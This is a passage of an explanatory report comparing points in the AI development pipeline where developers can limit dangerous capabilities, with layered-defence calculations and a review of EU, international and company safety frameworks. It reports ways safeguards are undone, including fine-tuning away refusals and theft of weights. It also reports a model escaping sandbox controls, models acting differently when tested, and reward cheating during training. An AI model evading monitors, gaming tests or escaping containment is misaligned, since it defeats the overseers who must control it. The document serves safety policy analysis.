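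Scarce knowledge includes unpublished results and tricks that specialists pass on in person. Search engines can't find it, and even later open-weight models may not have it if they are trained mainly on public text. Training on another model's outputs doesn't help if that model lacks the knowledge or never outputs it. A limit on scarce knowledge could therefore last much longer than the average lag suggests, unless models become good enough to work out the missing parts.

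When a task takes practised skill, another model is a better substitute if software can do the task than if a person must. An agent that can break into a network does the work itself, so its user doesn't need to learn how. Once an open-weight model has that skill, anyone who runs the model can use it, so the lag matters most for hacking. In a laboratory, someone still has to handle the cells, and another model can replace the limited model's advice but not the practice that person needs.

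## Comparing and combining the intervention points

A developer can use several intervention points at once, and the best combination depends on the capability and on who will hold the weights. In the table, "cheapest resource" means the one that takes the least effort for someone able to use it. For instance, a customer who can only send requests to a server can't fine-tune the model on ten examples unless the developer offers that service.

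| Intervention point | What it controls | Resulting state | Cheapest resource that undoes it | Who holds that resource | When the developer must decide | Reversible, or set per user? | Cost to legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: cap on compute | General ability | Not learned | Later training, or more compute at run time | Anyone who can pay for chips | Before pretraining | More training lifts it; same for all users | The model is worse at everything |
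| Pretraining: filtered text | Knowledge of the target domain | Not learned | Target-domain text, in a prompt or in fine-tuning | Specialists, or anyone if the text is public | Before pretraining | The developer can add the text later, at some expense; per user only with a second version | Some loss in neighbouring subjects |
| Pretraining: removable weights | Where the model stores that knowledge | Not learned in the stripped copy; withheld in the full one | Target-domain text, or the removed weights | Specialists; the developer | Before pretraining | Yes, on the developer's servers | A small loss of general performance |
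| Pretraining: suppression steps | How badly the model predicts target-domain text | Mostly not learned, with the rest suppressed | Target-domain text, in larger amounts than for filtering alone | Specialists, or anyone if the text is public | Before or during pretraining | Only by further training; same for all users | Some loss in neighbouring subjects |
| Fine-tuning: refusals and unlearning | Whether the model uses knowledge it has | Suppressed | A few examples and a little compute | Anyone with the weights or a fine-tuning service | After pretraining | The developer can retrain; per user only with a second version | Needless refusals, damage to neighbouring subjects |
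| Reinforcement learning: choice of tasks | Practised skill | Not learned, unless similar tasks teach it | Practice tasks and compute | Well-funded groups with the weights | Before each training run | More practice lifts it; same for all users | Small, unless ordinary programming tasks go too |
| Tools and permissions | Which actions the system can take | Withheld | The user's own tools | Customers who run their own tools; anyone with the weights | At any time | Yes | Some tasks fail or wait for approval; monitoring takes compute |
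| Scaffolding and run-time budget | How long a task the system can finish | Withheld | Better scaffolding | Any competent programmer with access | At any time | Yes | Long legitimate tasks suffer equally |
| Routing and access tiers | Who gets the strongest model | Withheld | Another model, or an approved account | Users of rival models; approved users | At any time | Yes | False alarms, mostly for specialists |

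### Early limits and late ones

Limits set in pretraining are hard for anyone, including the developer, to adjust or undo, because the model has to be taught what it lacks. Permissions, budgets and routers are settings in the software around the model. The developer can change them for a single user in a minute, but they work only while the developer runs that software.

A developer must also choose a filter before there is a model to test. If tests later show that the filter missed a dangerous subject, the developer must either repeat pretraining or use unlearning, which is much weaker. An overly strict filter is easier to correct, because the model can be trained on the missing text afterwards. Before an open release, which nobody can reverse, it therefore makes sense to filter too much rather than too little, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

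Late limits can be more precise because they can depend on who is asking and why. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question about a virus. A filtered model gives both the same poor answer, while an access tier can give the researcher a good one if the vetting works.

In the table, "at any time" means without retraining, though the change may still take effort. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security for research environments took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. In August, OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads for its Astra model on hold until it could move them to upgraded environments.

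Fine-tuning has some of the drawbacks of both pretraining and deployment-time limits. The limit is in the weights, so varying it by user requires making another model, as OpenAI did for security professionals who needed fewer refusals. The limit is also easy to undo. The main advantage of fine-tuning is that a developer can test a finished model, find a problem and address it within days.

Removable modules come closest to combining the advantages, though researchers have tried them only in fairly small models. The developer can decide after training which users get which modules, but still has to know before pretraining which subjects will need one.

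### Specialist knowledge through the pipeline

Suppose a developer plans to release a model's weights and wants the model to lack detailed knowledge of how to work with dangerous viruses. A compute cap would also limit unrelated capabilities, so filtering the training data is the better choice, with or without removable weights and suppression steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, which favours using it here.

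If a model's weights can be downloaded, the intervention points after pretraining add little. Refusals and unlearning are easy to undo, the choice of reinforcement learning tasks has little effect on facts the model learned by reading, and the download does not include permissions, budgets or routers. How well the limit holds therefore depends on how scarce the text removed from the training data is and whether the model can work out what is missing.

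If the developer hosts the model rather than releasing its weights, every intervention point can contribute. Refusals are more useful because users can't change the weights, and a classifier can check both the question and the answer. A token budget hardly helps, since a dangerous answer can be short.

Filtering and classifiers also support each other. A user who gets past the classifier may still receive a useless answer if the model was filtered. If the user then pastes in a technical paper to get a better answer, the classifier has more to detect. This works only if the model can't reconstruct the removed knowledge by itself.

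### Hacking skill through the pipeline

Hacking is much harder to limit in an open-weight model. Filtering and choosing reinforcement learning tasks both leave the ordinary programming ability that hacking relies on, as Moonshot's small reduction suggests. The later intervention points help as little as they do with limiting knowledge.

The developer's strongest options are to release a weaker model or to wait, though rivals may release a similar model in the meantime.

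On the developer's own servers, the late points have more effect on hacking than on knowledge, because an attack takes many steps and has to reach its target. Which of them apply depends on how someone uses the model:

- In the developer's own agent product, the developer controls the tools, the network, the scaffolding and the routing, so all of them can limit an attack.
- A customer who connects the model to their own computers supplies the tools and most of the scaffolding. Refusals, classifiers, token limits and account checks remain.
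- When the developer tests the model's full abilities, it often switches off refusals and classifiers on purpose. The sandbox, the network controls and the monitoring then have to contain the model by themselves, and in July they failed to do so at OpenAI.

An open-weight developer therefore has a reasonable method for limiting specialist knowledge but no comparable one for hacking. A company that hosts its model can limit both, but its limits on hacking depend almost entirely on controls that would be lost if someone stole the weights.

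### How layers combine

Since every limit has gaps, developers use several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this defence in depth, the use of independent layers of safeguards so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. It compares the approach to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is completely effective alone.

Suppose a dangerous request has to get past three layers, each of which fails 10% of the time (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

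0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of some shared cause that defeats all three at once. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1%

The shared cause makes failure about 21 times as likely and accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. A fourth layer with the same failure rate would lower the total only to about 2.0% if the shared cause defeats that layer too. Halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to about 1.1%. So once a developer has a few layers, it is more useful to find out what they have in common than to add another.

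A failure rate of 10% is plausible. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, the chance per attempt would be about 7%, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting past a layered defence. Someone who can try 1,000 times against a system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success.

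Several layers may fail together because they share a mistake about where the target domain ends. A developer might define dangerous biology by a list of known pathogens, then use that list to filter the training text, choose the examples for refusal training and write the classifier's instructions. If a dangerous technique applies to organisms that aren't on the list, all three layers will miss it, and so will any safety tests built from the same list. Having separate teams define the domain for the filter, the classifier and the tests would make this less likely, although experts trained in the same field may overlook the same things.

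A single weak point or configuration error can also defeat several late limits at once. This happened with the software service that OpenAI's agents shared. An account system that wrongly marks a user as approved could also switch off the router, the request limits and the tool restrictions for that person.

Theft of a model's weights removes every limit that depends on the developer's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025. But it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and says that some of the necessary protections would take years to build.

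Limits of different kinds help here. Suppose a developer combines pretraining filtering, refusal training and a router, each with a 10% failure rate, and the chance of theft is 2%. A thief can leave out the router and fine-tune away the refusals, but still has a filtered model. If the filter goes on failing only 10% of the time, the total is

0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If all three limits depended on the developer's servers, theft would defeat all of them and the total would again be 2.1%. The calculation overstates the filter's protection, because a thief with the right documents could retrain the model. It still gives a company that hosts its model a reason to limit some knowledge in pretraining, even if its classifiers work well.

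Some layers lie outside the AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, as well as ordinary computer security measures such as multi-factor authentication and offline backups. A DNA supplier's screening doesn't depend on the AI developer's filters, servers or weights, so it shares few causes of failure with them. But according to the report, there is little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-related threats.

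### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute. A company may train a larger model if it manages the risks, so the threshold is not a cap. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

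The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the Act. CSET calls the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. By December 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The code suggests measures at several intervention points. According to the law firm BCLP, the code's examples are filtering and cleaning training data, changing a model's behaviour, giving access in stages, and offering tools that help other companies deploy the model safely. A company can choose the measures that suit its model, but they must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before the company proceeds.

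The code requires evidence beyond test scores. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists model evaluations, information gathered independently of the model, modelling and estimates of the risk, and monitoring after release. Before placing a model on the market, the company must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks. The code also requires strong elicitation, which helps prevent evaluators from mistaking a suppressed capability for an absent one.

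The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no established mechanism for checking such decisions before release, and that company safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds. Nobody can do the layering calculation for a real system without estimates of how often each layer fails and what the layers have in common.

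### What the International AI Safety Report and company frameworks ask for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it makes no specific policy recommendations, and it does not rank one intervention point above another. It reviews filtering, unlearning, training against attacks, content filters, sandboxes and human oversight, and describes the weaknesses of each. Its closest statement to a demand is that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, using both the tests that closed models undergo and additional tests that account for fine-tuning by bad actors.

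According to the report, the risk may still be high even if testers find no dangerous behaviour, especially when they had little time or access. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. A low score is therefore better evidence of a limit when the testers tried hard to raise it and the model had no sign that it was being tested.

Most company frameworks rely on "if-then" commitments, under which a company applies stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harms, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model is rated "High", OpenAI must apply safeguards and security controls. If it is rated "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until its protections meet a higher standard. In August 2026, eWeek's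 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because they were out of date.

In early 2026, other companies' frameworks often made release depend on the result. Under Meta's framework, the company would not release a model with "High" risk and would stop developing one with "Critical" risk. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, mentioned open-source release as a possibility only at its lowest risk level.

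If-then commitments tend to lead companies toward interventions after pretraining, because a company tests a model's capabilities after training it. By then, filtering the pretraining data would require another pretraining run, so the natural responses to a dangerous result are refusals, classifiers and access tiers. To use filtering, the company would have to act on the previous model's results, or on a forecast, before training the next model.

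### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) discuss several kinds in *Safety Cases*, two of which fit limits on capability. One is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, and the other is that control measures would prevent one.

An inability argument suits capabilities that a model never learned, and it needs evidence that strong elicitation and fine-tuning don't bring them out. If a developer withholds a capability instead, a control argument is more suitable, with evidence that the barriers hold against the most capable model and the most determined user. Suppression is harder to defend with either argument, because the capability and the barrier are both in the weights. The inability argument fails because the model still has the capability, and the control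 argument is weaker because anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove the barrier.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

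OpenAI's guidelines focus on how a model behaves during training and what it can access. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends removing tasks that reward cheating, penalising attempts to exploit the test environment, and having partly trained models attack the sandbox to find its gaps. A live monitor should be able to alert staff and automatically pause a run. Developers should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that would block the run.

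Most of this evidence would support a control argument. A sandbox that withstands repeated attacks and a monitor that catches planted misbehaviour are good reasons to think a training run will stay contained. They provide little evidence of what the model will be able to do after training, and the guidelines don't cover deployment.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote with the EU's AI Act and a Californian law in mind, covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model will get around oversight. The September guidelines address internal deployment, which the framework mostly leaves out and where the attack on Hugging Face originated.

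OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains its leading models without live internet access. As a model gains broader access, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. At each stage, it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient, given the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.
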